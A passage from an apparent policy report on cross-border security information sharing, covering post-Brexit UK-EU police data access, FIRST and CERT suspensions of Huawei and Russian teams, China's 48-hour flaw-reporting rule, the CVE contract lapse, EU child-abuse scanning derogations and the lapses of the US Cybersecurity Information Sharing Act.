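The substitute depends on other countries doing extra work, known as double-keying. An Italian officer who has put a fugitive on the Schengen list must enter him again at Interpol before British police can see him. Rodhouse reported more Interpol notices in the first weeks, particularly from Belgium and Italy, and saw "no big loss" of alerts. The committee asked how the government would persuade other countries to keep double-keying. Kevin Foster, the minister responsible, replied that the government had been "engaging with Member States",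 but the committee did not accept this as clear evidence of a plan.

NCA staff then copied each notice by hand onto the Police National Computer so that officers on patrol could see it. This took a few hours, and the agency was testing software that could do it in about 15 minutes. The Home Office hoped to make the transfer closer to real time by the end of 2021, and planned a new alert platform to share data with EU countries within two or three years. Border officers used a different watch list. Sir Charles Montgomery, a former head of the Border Force, said that Schengen alerts had flowed into it almost seamlessly, whereas staff had to enter Interpol alerts by hand.

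Faster copying in London doesn't help a British force looking for someone in the EU. Suppose a man wanted in Glasgow is living in Valencia and the police there stop him for speeding. Before 2021, a check of his name would have brought up the British alert. Now Britain circulates its warrant through an Interpol red notice, and Davies and Carrapico found that European officers cannot see those on their handheld devices. He might be caught at an external EU border or when he deals with immigration officials, but in most EU countries a red notice gives no power of arrest, so British officers would have to send the warrant itself before he left. They concluded that the chance of catching someone this way by luck "has in real terms ended".

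Fugitives coming to Britain can escape notice for a related reason. A European Arrest Warrant reaches every EU country through the Schengen list, regardless of where police think the suspect is. Britain needs a separate warrant, which judges in some EU countries will issue only if the suspect has a clear connection to Britain. A suspect who turns up unexpectedly in Leeds may therefore not be in any system that police there can search.

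### The evidence of harm

There is little evidence that the changes damaged particular investigations. The Lords took most of their evidence before the arrangement was two months old. Davies and Carrapico relied on academic literature, a roundtable and interviews with police, prosecutors and officials in Scotland and the EU. They report slower answers to requests and more work for Scottish police and prosecutors, and warn that a wanted criminal "could travel to the UK undetected". Their interviewees use these systems and probably understand how they fail, but their accounts cannot show how many arrests Britain has missed.

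The harm that the study establishes most definitely comes from limits on extradition rather than lost access to databases. Thirteen EU countries stopped or restricted extraditing their own citizens to Britain after it left, and according to the study, some people wanted for serious offences have escaped justice as a result. Poland, which caused the most difficulty, has since changed its law.

The absence of documented failures is weak evidence that the substitute works, because an officer who unknowingly lets a wanted man drive on won't record a mistake. Better evidence would be hard to collect. Researchers could compare the number of arrests that followed alerts before and after 2020, but the pandemic reduced travel in the same months and would distort the result.

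### How the arrangement can be suspended or ended

Either side can end Part Three at any time with nine months' notice and keep the rest of the trade agreement, which takes twelve months' notice to end. Part Three can end sooner if Britain or an EU country leaves the European Convention on Human Rights, which takes six months. Police cooperation could stop the day the departure took effect. The House of Lords European Union Committee welcomed this condition. Foster told the committee he could not foresee Britain ending the agreement, but in 2025 his own party, the Conservatives, promised to leave the convention, as did Reform UK.

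A side can also suspend all or some of Part Three if it finds "serious and systemic" failings in the other's protection of human rights, the rule of law or personal data. The suspension takes effect on the first day of the third month after the notice. The other side may then suspend the rest of Part Three with three months' notice, so a dispute over passenger records could stop the exchange of fingerprints.

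Data protection is the more likely cause of trouble, and leaving the EU weakened Britain's position. When the EU's Court of Justice examines how a member state's spies collect data, that state can rely on a national security exemption in the EU treaties. Britain no longer can, so the same British surveillance law faces a stricter test than it did when Britain was a member. Nóra Ní Loideáin, a legal scholar, told the committee that the power to suspend made all the other arrangements in Part Three "extremely vulnerable". She thought that if the government left the law as it was, the EU could cite as an example a British judgment that had found defects in the rules on police use of facial recognition. She did not say that these defects alone were serious and systemic.

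Cooperation could also suffer if Britain lost its adequacy decisions, the European Commission's rulings that a country protects personal data about as well as EU law does. The Commission granted Britain two in June 2021 and renewed them in December 2025, but a court could strike them down, as it did with two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States. Foster said that Part Three could operate without such a decision and that the bar for suspension was high. He was right that losing adequacy would not end cooperation automatically, but the agreement mentions that loss when it describes the failings that justify suspension, and nobody has tested how losing adequacy would affect a decision to suspend.

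Administrative mistakes also affect trust. The committee noted reports that the Home Office had failed to tell EU countries about more than 112,000 criminal convictions, and the department acknowledged in January 2021 that it had wiped 15,000 Police National Computer records by mistake. Britain also risked breaching the agreement because its computer system for passenger records could not delete them on time. The agreement therefore gave Britain a temporary exemption, but the EU's data protection supervisor questioned whether the exemption might last too long.

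EU law will also keep changing. The agreement's rules on DNA and fingerprints come with 91 pages of EU legislation, and officials insisted that Britain could choose whether to follow later amendments. The committee answered that Britain could lose access to the data if it did not follow them.

### Attempts to restore access in 2026

Some witnesses in 2021 hoped that the committee of British and EU officials overseeing Part Three would gradually widen Britain's role at Europol. Davies and Carrapico found that the committee could only monitor the existing text, which left the agreement "frozen in time". They suggested using the review of the trade agreement due in 2026 to negotiate improvements. One improvement would be for Europol to put British warrants on the Schengen list for Britain. Britain would still have no direct access, but the patrol in Valencia would see the alert. Denmark's arrangement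 at Europol already works in much the same way.

The review is now complete. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), issued after a summit on 20 November, affirms that the agreement "functions effectively", apart from "certain barriers" that need more work. The parties were judging their own agreement, including trade, so their conclusion is weak evidence about policing. In May 2025, the two sides had agreed to explore sharing facial images as well as fingerprints and DNA. A return to the Schengen system would be much harder to negotiate. In 2020, the Commission's position was that a country outside both the EU and Schengen could not legally take part.

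The Regulation that the European Commission proposed on 24 June 2026 would let the EU offer direct access to some Europol systems to the countries associated with Schengen (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). These countries would have to contribute information and money, and could take part in some of Europol's governing bodies. Britain is not in this group, and Denmark does not clearly fit either, because it is an EU member with an opt-out. Norwegian police could therefore one day directly search systems from which Danish police still have to request information.

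Neither country would lose its present terms when the Regulation took effect, because existing agreements would stay in force until they expired or new ones replaced them. Britain might gain from a provision that lets Europol analyse intelligence jointly with partners outside the EU. But the EU plans to link and centralise its police databases. Davies and Carrapico warn that Britain could then lose the fingerprints and passenger records it now receives, unless it negotiates access to the new systems in time.

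EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, opposes wider access. *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* objects that the new systems would open Europol's tools to countries outside the EU. EDRi also expects automatic uploads from national police to increase the number of people whose data Europol obtains unlawfully. The Commission replies that its plan keeps independent supervision and adds safeguards such as logs of who has used the data. Member states were still working on the text this autumn, and the Austrian Parliament lists a Council working paper on it dated 21 October.

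## Computer emergency response networks under sanctions and funding cuts

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) try to stop attacks and repair the damage, often before anyone knows who is responsible, whereas police use Europol mainly to find out who committed a crime. CERTs exchange much of their information across borders without a treaty or a court order, because they trust each other with the details. Since 2019, sanctions, a Chinese reporting law and American budget cuts have each weakened part of this system.

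### From the Morris worm to a worldwide forum

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He intended a harmless experiment, but the worm reached thousands of machines and brought the Internet to a halt. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists spent two days working by email and telephone to stop it. They sometimes wondered whether a repair they had received was another virus, or whether a caller was really from MIT, but they succeeded because many of them already knew each other.

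DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the network, then set up the first CERT, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. People could call it at any hour. More teams followed, mostly in US government agencies, but they did not work well together at first. In October 1989 another worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected computers around the world. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and because of small errors they did not realise they were all studying the same program. According to FIRST, the organisation that grew out of this failure, differences of language, time zone and technical convention also made it harder to work together.

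FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, began in 1990 with eleven teams, nine of them US government agencies. By March 1993 it had 21 teams, five from Europe and the rest from the United States. The first African teams joined in 2010. In *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*, Knowles (2025) puts the membership at 830 teams in 113 countries.

The Pittsburgh centre helped other countries start teams partly because hackers abroad were attacking American networks. In 1991 two Danes tried to break into NASA's computers, and the centre worked with Danish police and a Danish computing centre to find them. The Danish research network formed its own response team that summer. Australian universities formed one too, after hackers used the universities' computers to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so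 the universities stood to lose money if they could not stop such attacks.

European teams wanted help in their own time zone. From 1997 to 1999 they tried a central coordinator, EuroCERT, but some found it too "top-down" and the teams could not agree on what it should do. In 2000 they formed a looser group, TF-CSIRT (CSIRT is another name for a CERT), which still meets three times a year. The EU later gave cooperation a legal basis with its 2016 directive on network security, which created the CSIRTs network, where each member state's designated teams meet with the EU institutions' own team. A 2022 directive requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the incident also affects another member state, the national authorities must tell that state.

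### How a warning travels

A team needs to know whom it is dealing with before it sends a foreign team the details of an attack. FIRST's original rules required an existing member to nominate a candidate team and two-thirds of the steering committee to approve it. The candidate also had to state whom it served, whom to contact and how to reach it securely. HostingAdvice describes a later version in which two members sponsor the candidate and at least one of them visits it. An analyst in Seoul can therefore send a malware sample to a stranger in Bogotá knowing that another member has visited the stranger's team.

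TF-CSIRT recognises teams at three levels. It acknowledges a "listed" team as genuine. An "accredited" team has also passed a check against agreed practices, and a "certified" team has passed a further audit of how mature its organisation and procedures are. The public directory gives each team's contact details, office hours and often an encryption key for confidential messages.

The sender then labels the warning to show how widely it may be shared. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. In the hypothetical examples below, a response team is dealing with the gang that locked the hospital's files in Lisbon.

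| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The hospital's name, before it has told its patients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A copy of the ransom letter |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | The addresses of servers the gang is using |
| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | The gang's usual methods |
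| CLEAR | Anyone | Instructions for installing a patch |

For a national response team, "clients" include the organisations it protects. Chile's team could therefore pass an AMBER warning to a hospital in Santiago that needed it, but would have to ask the sender before telling a newspaper. The labels are a convention among professionals and do not override the law. FIRST states that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. It also makes the sender responsible for checking that recipients understand the labels.

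Common formats let computers read the warnings. A STIX file can link a gang to its malicious software and the internet addresses it uses, and the TAXII protocol passes such files between servers. MISP, a free platform that a Luxembourg response team maintains, stores similar records and automatically copies new ones between participating organisations. A hospital's firewall can then block an address before anyone there has read the warning. This works best for things that stay the same between attacks, such as a file or a server. An instruction that makes a chatbot misbehave is harder to share in this form because the attacker can reword it.

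### The Melissa virus

Parts of this system already worked when the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, before most of the labels and formats existed. Melissa travelled inside a Word document. When someone opened it, the virus emailed copies to the first 50 people in their address book, and it spread around the world faster than any previous virus.

The virus struck on Friday 26 March, and the Pittsburgh centre soon received calls from the Netherlands, Sweden, Singapore, Britain, Qatar, New Zealand and Canada. It wrote an advisory, which other teams passed on to the people they served. The Australian team posted it online, and the German academic network's team sent it to a mailing list. A Japanese team published it in Japanese, so system administrators in Japan could read the advice without knowing of the Pittsburgh centre.

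Information travelled much more slowly in the other direction. FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members on how badly the virus had hit them and write a worldwide summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a German who helped build the European network, told Slayton and Clarke that "most of the global map was blank". In a 1999 report, he and Moira West-Brown, of the Pittsburgh centre, called for better coordination but doubted that any single organisation could win the trust of every nation.

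Automatic sharing would shorten those four days now, but it cannot produce reports from a country that has no team or whose team the others have suspended.

### Huawei's suspension

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps the list, says it covers organisations that the government believes threaten national security or foreign policy. American suppliers need a licence to send these organisations goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules. FIRST is incorporated in the United States, and in September it suspended Huawei, whose security team had been a member since 2010, to comply with the rules (TechNode, 2019).

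Huawei lost access to an automated platform on which FIRST members share malware, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. FIRST disagreed with the policy it was enforcing. In a statement in its *Press Releases*, it urged everyone to "limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders" and said that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part like any other member.

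Confidentiality made the legal problem worse. US export rules generally do not restrict freely available information, so Huawei could still read public advisories. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the Internet and is also based in the United States, acknowledged in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it had to obey the same law, but it works mostly in public, and Huawei's engineers kept taking part. FIRST's members join largely for information that is not public. A closed channel between American and Chinese AI companies could run into the same rules.

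The US government made an exception for security flaws, first in a temporary licence and from August 2020 in a permanent rule. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the rule permits disclosures about flaws in Huawei's own equipment when they are part of research needed to keep existing networks secure. An American researcher can therefore tell Huawei about a flaw in one of its routers. The wording does not obviously cover a warning that a gang has begun attacking telephone companies, which is the kind of information members of FIRST share with each other.

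Huawei found other channels, including OIC-CERT, the response network of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its team joined with sponsors from the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*. In Europe, the TF-CSIRT directory shows that Huawei twice became a candidate for accreditation and failed, in August 2020 and again in December 2024. The team is still listed there, so anyone who finds a flaw in Huawei's products can look up where to report it.

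It is not clear whether Huawei has returned to FIRST. Its TF-CSIRT entry, last changed in November 2025, lists its FIRST status as "No Member since 02 Sep 2019". Ransomware.live, a site that tracks ransomware gangs, took Huawei's details from TF-CSIRT in its March 2026 list, *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, but by July its *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* gave FIRST as the source. FIRST may have readmitted the company between those dates. But the site also credits FIRST for details of Russian teams that FIRST had suspended, so its lists may not distinguish suspended members from active ones.

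There is also no good measure of the harm from Huawei's suspension from FIRST. TechNode warned in 2019 that it could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk, and Android Authority thought patches might arrive more slowly, but both were predictions. Testing them would require comparing how quickly Huawei fixed flaws before and after the suspension, and separating the suspension's effect from the other effects of American sanctions.

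### The suspension of Russian and Belarusian teams

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, according to its directory, TF-CSIRT suspended the accreditation of RU-CERT, a non-commercial team that handles incidents for Russian networks. FIRST suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in March. It began a statement on 25 March by affirming that it should be "an inclusive organization with broad global participation". By 28 March Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had received a letter suspending its team for industrial control systems.

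Kaspersky (2022) replied that its suspension from FIRST undermined the trust on which the industry depends, and that experts from different countries had agreed on impartiality and open cooperation decades earlier. CovertAction Magazine, which is strongly critical of American foreign policy, lists RU-CERT and the Bank of Russia's response team among the other suspended members. The bank was under American and European sanctions by then. The magazine also presents FIRST as a tool of the American government and says that the United States and its allies obstructed a Russian plan for an international register of contact points. The United Nations nevertheless opened a directory of government contact points in May 2024.

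The suspensions closed the private exchange, but teams can still contact each other in ordinary ways. If a response team in Prague finds a gang controlling its attacks from a rented server in Moscow, it can look up RU-CERT's address in the TF-CSIRT directory and ask for help shutting the server down, or it can write to the company that rents the server out. Neither has to answer, but before 2022 RU-CERT had more reason to, because it had a reputation to protect among teams whose help it might soon need.

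FIRST's press releases up to September 2025 announced no readmission of the Russian or Belarusian teams. TF-CSIRT's directory still lists RU-CERT as a full member of FIRST, and in July 2026 Ransomware.live's *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* cited FIRST as its source for several Russian teams. Neither listing is good evidence of a return, because directories can go uncorrected for years.

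No one has published a count of the warnings that the suspensions stopped. Even FIRST would have difficulty counting them, since its members communicate largely through private messages and unsent warnings leave no record.

### China's 48-hour rule and Microsoft's response

A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Nobody may publish the details before a fix exists unless the authorities agree. The regulation also bars anyone from giving undisclosed details to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft, but may not warn a colleague at a German response team.

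Flaws are most useful to attackers before the maker has fixed them, and makers usually can't write and test a patch within 48 hours. The ministry therefore receives a steady supply of exploitable flaws in products used worldwide. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that bodies connected with China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had access to information reported under the rule. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report flaws, within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

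The Chinese government soon showed that it expected prompt reports. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a huge number of programs use. He told the American foundation that maintains it, as international practice recommends. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Because Log4j was not Alibaba's product, the case gave other Chinese companies a reason to report more than the text of the rule required.

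Microsoft said in its annual security report for 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more previously unknown flaws in attacks, and that this probably reflected the first full year of mandatory reporting under the rule. The timing fits, but those groups may also have become better at finding flaws themselves, and Microsoft can count only the attacks it detects.

Microsoft introduced its own restrictions in July 2025, after a suspected leak of advance warnings about its SharePoint servers. It had given selected security companies early warnings since 2008, and in 2012 it expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking. The 2025 restrictions cover every member that has to report flaws to its government. Bloomberg reported that these firms now get a general written description instead of attack code, at the same time as Microsoft releases the patch.

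Chinese customers can therefore still install the patch on the day it comes out, but their security companies have less time to prepare defences for customers who install it late. It is not known whether the change has reduced attacks.

### The near-loss of the CVE catalogue

Countries that will not share a confidential warning still use the same numbers for software flaws. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has given each known flaw a number since 1999. CVE-2017-17254, for example, is a flaw in Huawei equipment that lets an attacker crash it by sending malformed data. A telephone company in Kenya, a researcher in Japan and Huawei can all use that number to refer to the same flaw. Companies' security software also depends on the numbers to identify which machines need patches.

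MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. Existing records would have stayed online, but new flaws might have gone without numbers, and two teams could have studied the same problem without realising it, as in 1989. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. It later attributed the trouble to contract administration and said it had never lacked the money.

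The CVE catalogue did not stop, so the only measurable effect was on people's plans. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation that could take over the catalogue and end its dependence on one government. In May 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which EU law already required it to build. The database draws heavily on CVE records and adds European identification numbers to them. If the American catalogue closed, the database would keep the old information available, but Europeans would have to do far more of the recording of new flaws.

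GCVE, a system started by the Luxembourg team that maintains MISP, gives each participating organisation its own prefix so that it can number flaws without asking a central office. Older CVE numbers carry over under the prefix 0, so the Huawei flaw also appears as GCVE-0-2017-17254. No single government can shut such a system down by failing to renew a contract. However, two organisations may give the same flaw different numbers, and somebody must then notice and link them.

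These alternatives have so far supplemented CVE without replacing it. The 11-month extension ran out in March 2026, but the catalogue has continued with MITRE in its central role. GCVE's database shows Huawei issuing CVE numbers under MITRE's authority, with 65 records in a recent 180-day period. Huawei therefore contributes to a catalogue that the US government pays for, even though an American export rule pushed it out of FIRST. CVE's openness probably explains much of the difference, because each record goes to everyone at once and gives no member privileged access.

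### Cuts to American sharing bodies

The United States has also reduced the number of people who can receive a warning and act on it. CISA had about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them within the year. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents and was then examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. In March it ended an advisory council that let companies and officials discuss threats in closed meetings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed that autumn, adding legal uncertainty.

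The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center provided free threat intelligence to states, cities, schools and public utilities, largely at federal expense. The federal government cut the centre's funding in March 2025 and let the agreement that supported it end on 30 September. The centre stayed open by charging for membership. A separate centre for election offices lost its federal funding earlier that year.

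Suppose the German national team finds that a gang has the passwords for a water utility in a small Ohio town. It has no contact there, so it sends the warning to CISA. Before the cuts, CISA could have asked the Multi-State center to reach the utility through its network of members. If the town has decided not to pay for membership, someone at CISA must now look up the utility and call it. That may take an hour on a quiet day and much longer during a large attack, when hundreds of towns need the same call.

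In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build response teams and other defences. FIRST was not on the list, and American companies and agencies can still belong to it.

The staff and budget figures measure how much capacity the country lost, but not how many attacks succeeded as a result. Some of the work moved to states and private companies, and some of it may have been wasteful. The effect of the cuts would be easier to judge if CISA published how long foreign warnings took to reach the organisations they concerned.

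### Whether technical sharing can stay out of politics

Kaspersky and FIRST have both argued that incident responders should cooperate regardless of relations between their governments, and the practical case for this is good. An attack on Huawei's equipment can disrupt hospitals and banks in countries that have no quarrel with China or the United States, and a gang that robs Russian companies one month may rob French ones the next. When responders stop sharing information, attackers can use the same method for longer on both sides of a political divide.

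The historical case is weaker. The US military paid for the first CERT, in Pittsburgh, which trained foreign teams partly to protect American networks. American agencies made up most of FIRST's founding members. Governments allowed responders considerable freedom because cooperation served the governments' own interests. Even in quieter times, some responders doubted that trust could spread much further. In 2003 Andrew Cormack, who ran the British academic team, suggested that "maybe the concept of trust would not scale" beyond regional groups.

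The opposing argument is that sharing information with a rival helps it carry out attacks. China's reporting rule strengthens this argument because it can require an engineer to report a flaw to the state even if he promised his source to keep it confidential. FIRST's RED label does not exempt him from that requirement. The argument is strongest for attack code and unfixed flaws. Information about who is behind an intrusion can also be dangerous to share. If the German team found Chinese state hackers inside a telephone company, telling China's national team which server had exposed them could help the hackers avoid detection.

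Much of what responders exchange carries far less risk. A patch protects whoever installs it, a phone number for the night shift is no use in an attack, and a warning about a criminal gang helps any country the gang attacks. The American rule on Huawei makes a limited allowance for such exchanges by letting researchers report flaws in the company's own equipment. Microsoft also kept sending Chinese firms a description of each flaw when it withdrew the attack code. FIRST's suspensions were much less selective. They cut off Huawei's access to malicious software samples and to the contacts its engineers would have called for help, and they did the same to a Russian team whose job was to protect bank customers from theft.

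## What happened when the legal permission to share expired

FIRST suspended Huawei because an American export rule left it little choice. Legal permission to share can also lapse because legislators miss a deadline. Since 2020 this has happened twice in the EU, to companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, and twice in the United States, to companies that share cyber threat data. Each change in the law has an exact date, so it is possible to compare how much information companies shared before and after.

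### How a report reaches foreign police

Companies that find suspected child abuse material on their services report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit whose CyberTipline is a clearing house for much of the world. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, 93.5% of which concerned places outside the United States (NCMEC, 2022).

Suppose a man in Ghent sends an illegal photograph to a man in Antwerp through an American company's messaging service. The company's software turns the photograph into a hash, a digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. If it finds a match, the company reports the photograph to NCMEC. The company may also send other information, such as account details and information about a potential victim (European Commission's first review of the scanning rules,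 on EU Monitor). NCMEC works out which country the report concerns and makes it available to the police there. Many reports pass through Europol, which processed 1.1 million of them across 24 European countries in 2025 (Manaud, 2026, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The Belgian police then check whether the photograph is illegal in Belgium and try to identify the sender.

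A message between two Belgians therefore reaches the Belgian police through the United States. This happens only if the company scans the message, and European law stopped clearly permitting such scans.

### The first European lapse

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It originally applied to traditional telephone services, but on 21 December 2020 it began to cover webmail and messaging too. It had no exception for detecting child abuse. Legislators were negotiating a temporary exception, known as a derogation, but did not finish in time, so each company had to decide whether to keep scanning.

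Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo said publicly that they would. Facebook was not among them, and Safe Online's *12th SO Global Knowledge Exchange Webinar Recap* (2021) records a question about the impact of "Facebook's shutdown of reporting in the EU". NCMEC published several measurements of what followed.

| Period | What NCMEC counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First three weeks from 21 December 2020 | Reports about the EU | −46% |
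| First six weeks | Reports about the EU | −51% |
| First 18 weeks | Reports about the EU | −58% |
| All of 2021, compared with 2020 | Reports made available to EU countries | −47% |
| All of 2021, compared with 2020 | Images, videos and other files in those reports | −58% |

The 58% figure appears twice by coincidence. The one campaigners usually quote is for the fall in reports during the 18 weeks to late April 2021. A later NCMEC notice (2026) describes that fall as lasting until the derogation took effect on 2 August, but the measurement stopped three months earlier. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse material removed from the internet, attributes the fall to "EU-based services", but NCMEC counted reports about the EU, whichever country the company was in.

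NCMEC acknowledged that other factors may have contributed, but two comparisons suggest that the legal change caused most of the fall. Reports about the rest of the world rose by 39% in 2021. And the number of files in reports about the EU dropped from 4.3 million to 1.8 million, then rose to 5.2 million in 2022, the derogation's first full year.

The recovery was slow to begin. The total number of reports in 2021 was 47% lower than in 2020. If reports had stayed 58% down until August 2021 and then returned to normal at once, the total would have been only about a third lower. This calculation is rough because NCMEC's 58% figure compares the 18 weeks with the weeks just before them, not with 2020 as a whole. But NCMEC's *Briefly* also says that the downward trend continued through 2021 even after scanning had a legal basis again.

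Facebook's decision could explain most of the fall. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, identified 3.6 million items of abuse material involving EU users, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft together identified roughly 11,000. If the proportions were similar in 2020, the companies that carried on would have added little to the total.

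The number of files in reports about the EU also fell by about half even while the derogation remained in force, from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023, which prevents it from reading them and may explain part of the decline. Reports of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, rose from about 7,700 to 106,000 over the same two years.

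### The second European lapse

The derogation expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament failed to agree on a position for negotiating an extension. Catherine de Bolle, Europol's executive director, had warned that its expiry "would result in a serious reduction" in reports. NCMEC announced that companies could no longer scan voluntarily. The IWF, which also wanted the derogation back, said that no rule explicitly prohibited scanning but that companies had lost their clear legal basis for it.

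This time Meta kept scanning, as did Google, Microsoft and Snapchat, which reaffirmed their commitment on the day the derogation expired. In June, Germany's federal police were still receiving over 10,000 reports a month, and the lapse had changed nothing, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

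The German count is the best evidence so far, because NCMEC's most recent country figures are for 2025. It covers only one country and stops more than a month before the lapse ended. It may also include reports about public posts, which companies could scan without the derogation. Even so, a fall as large as the one in 2021 would have been hard to miss in a country the size of Germany.

The EU restored the derogation on 31 July 2026, and it will apply until 3 April 2028. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026), the derogation no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiations on a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control", have been going on since 2022.

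### The privacy objections

Opponents of scanning argue that companies search everyone's private messages to find a very small number of offenders. In 2023 Microsoft processed over 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, or one in every 370,000. Opponents also doubt that the software is as accurate as its supporters claim, and point to innocent people who have been accused. They fear that governments could use the same tools to search for other kinds of content.

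The IWF replies that a hash list can only match images already on it, and that nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. That is a good answer for known images, but a weaker one for software that looks for new images or grooming, because it has to classify material no analyst has seen. Yubo reported that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases such software flagged in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. Google's error rate for hash matching was about 1% in 2023 and about 0.5% in 2024.

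These rates measure different things. Google counted flagged items that its reviewers rejected, while Meta counted items it restored after users appealed, which leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged but did not appeal. Meta's rate for 2023 was therefore only 0.32%, although users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items and won about 11,600 times. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. The Commission concluded that the companies' information was "not necessarily comparable". None of them had used its standard form, which they said had arrived too late. Many member states also sent their figures late, and some sent only partial figures or none.

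There is a similar dispute over how useful the reports are to police. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts then reviewed the reports it had made available to Switzerland in 2020 and estimated that at least 63% of those based on images contained graphic abuse material. NCMEC's figure leaves out reports without images, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Swiss police did not respond to NCMEC's attempts to clarify their figure.

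An AI company that searched its users' conversations for misuse and reported what it found to police abroad could expect the same objections. It could answer them better if all companies had agreed beforehand on how to count mistakes.

### What the American law protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious server's address, and measures to defend against the attack. Suppose a hospital chain in Texas receives an email carrying malicious software and wants to send copies to a rival chain and the government. Its lawyers might worry that a patient whose details appear in the email will sue, or that antitrust authorities will ask why competitors are exchanging private information. Once the government has the email, a journalist could also request it under freedom-of-information law.

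The law removes all three risks. It protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the exchange from antitrust law and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that shares must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

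The law does not mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from sharing information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO did not mention how soon the existing protection would expire.

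### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the law a life of ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
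| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The law firm Wiley says in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the second extension applied retroactively to September 2025, covering the gaps. ("CISA" in the title is the law, not the agency.) A company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have known that Congress would do this.

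Most members of Congress who work on the subject want a long renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked one because he wants the law to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without changes. Industry groups hope to get around the dispute by using the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) suggested the matter might fall to the next Congress.

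### Evidence of reduced sharing

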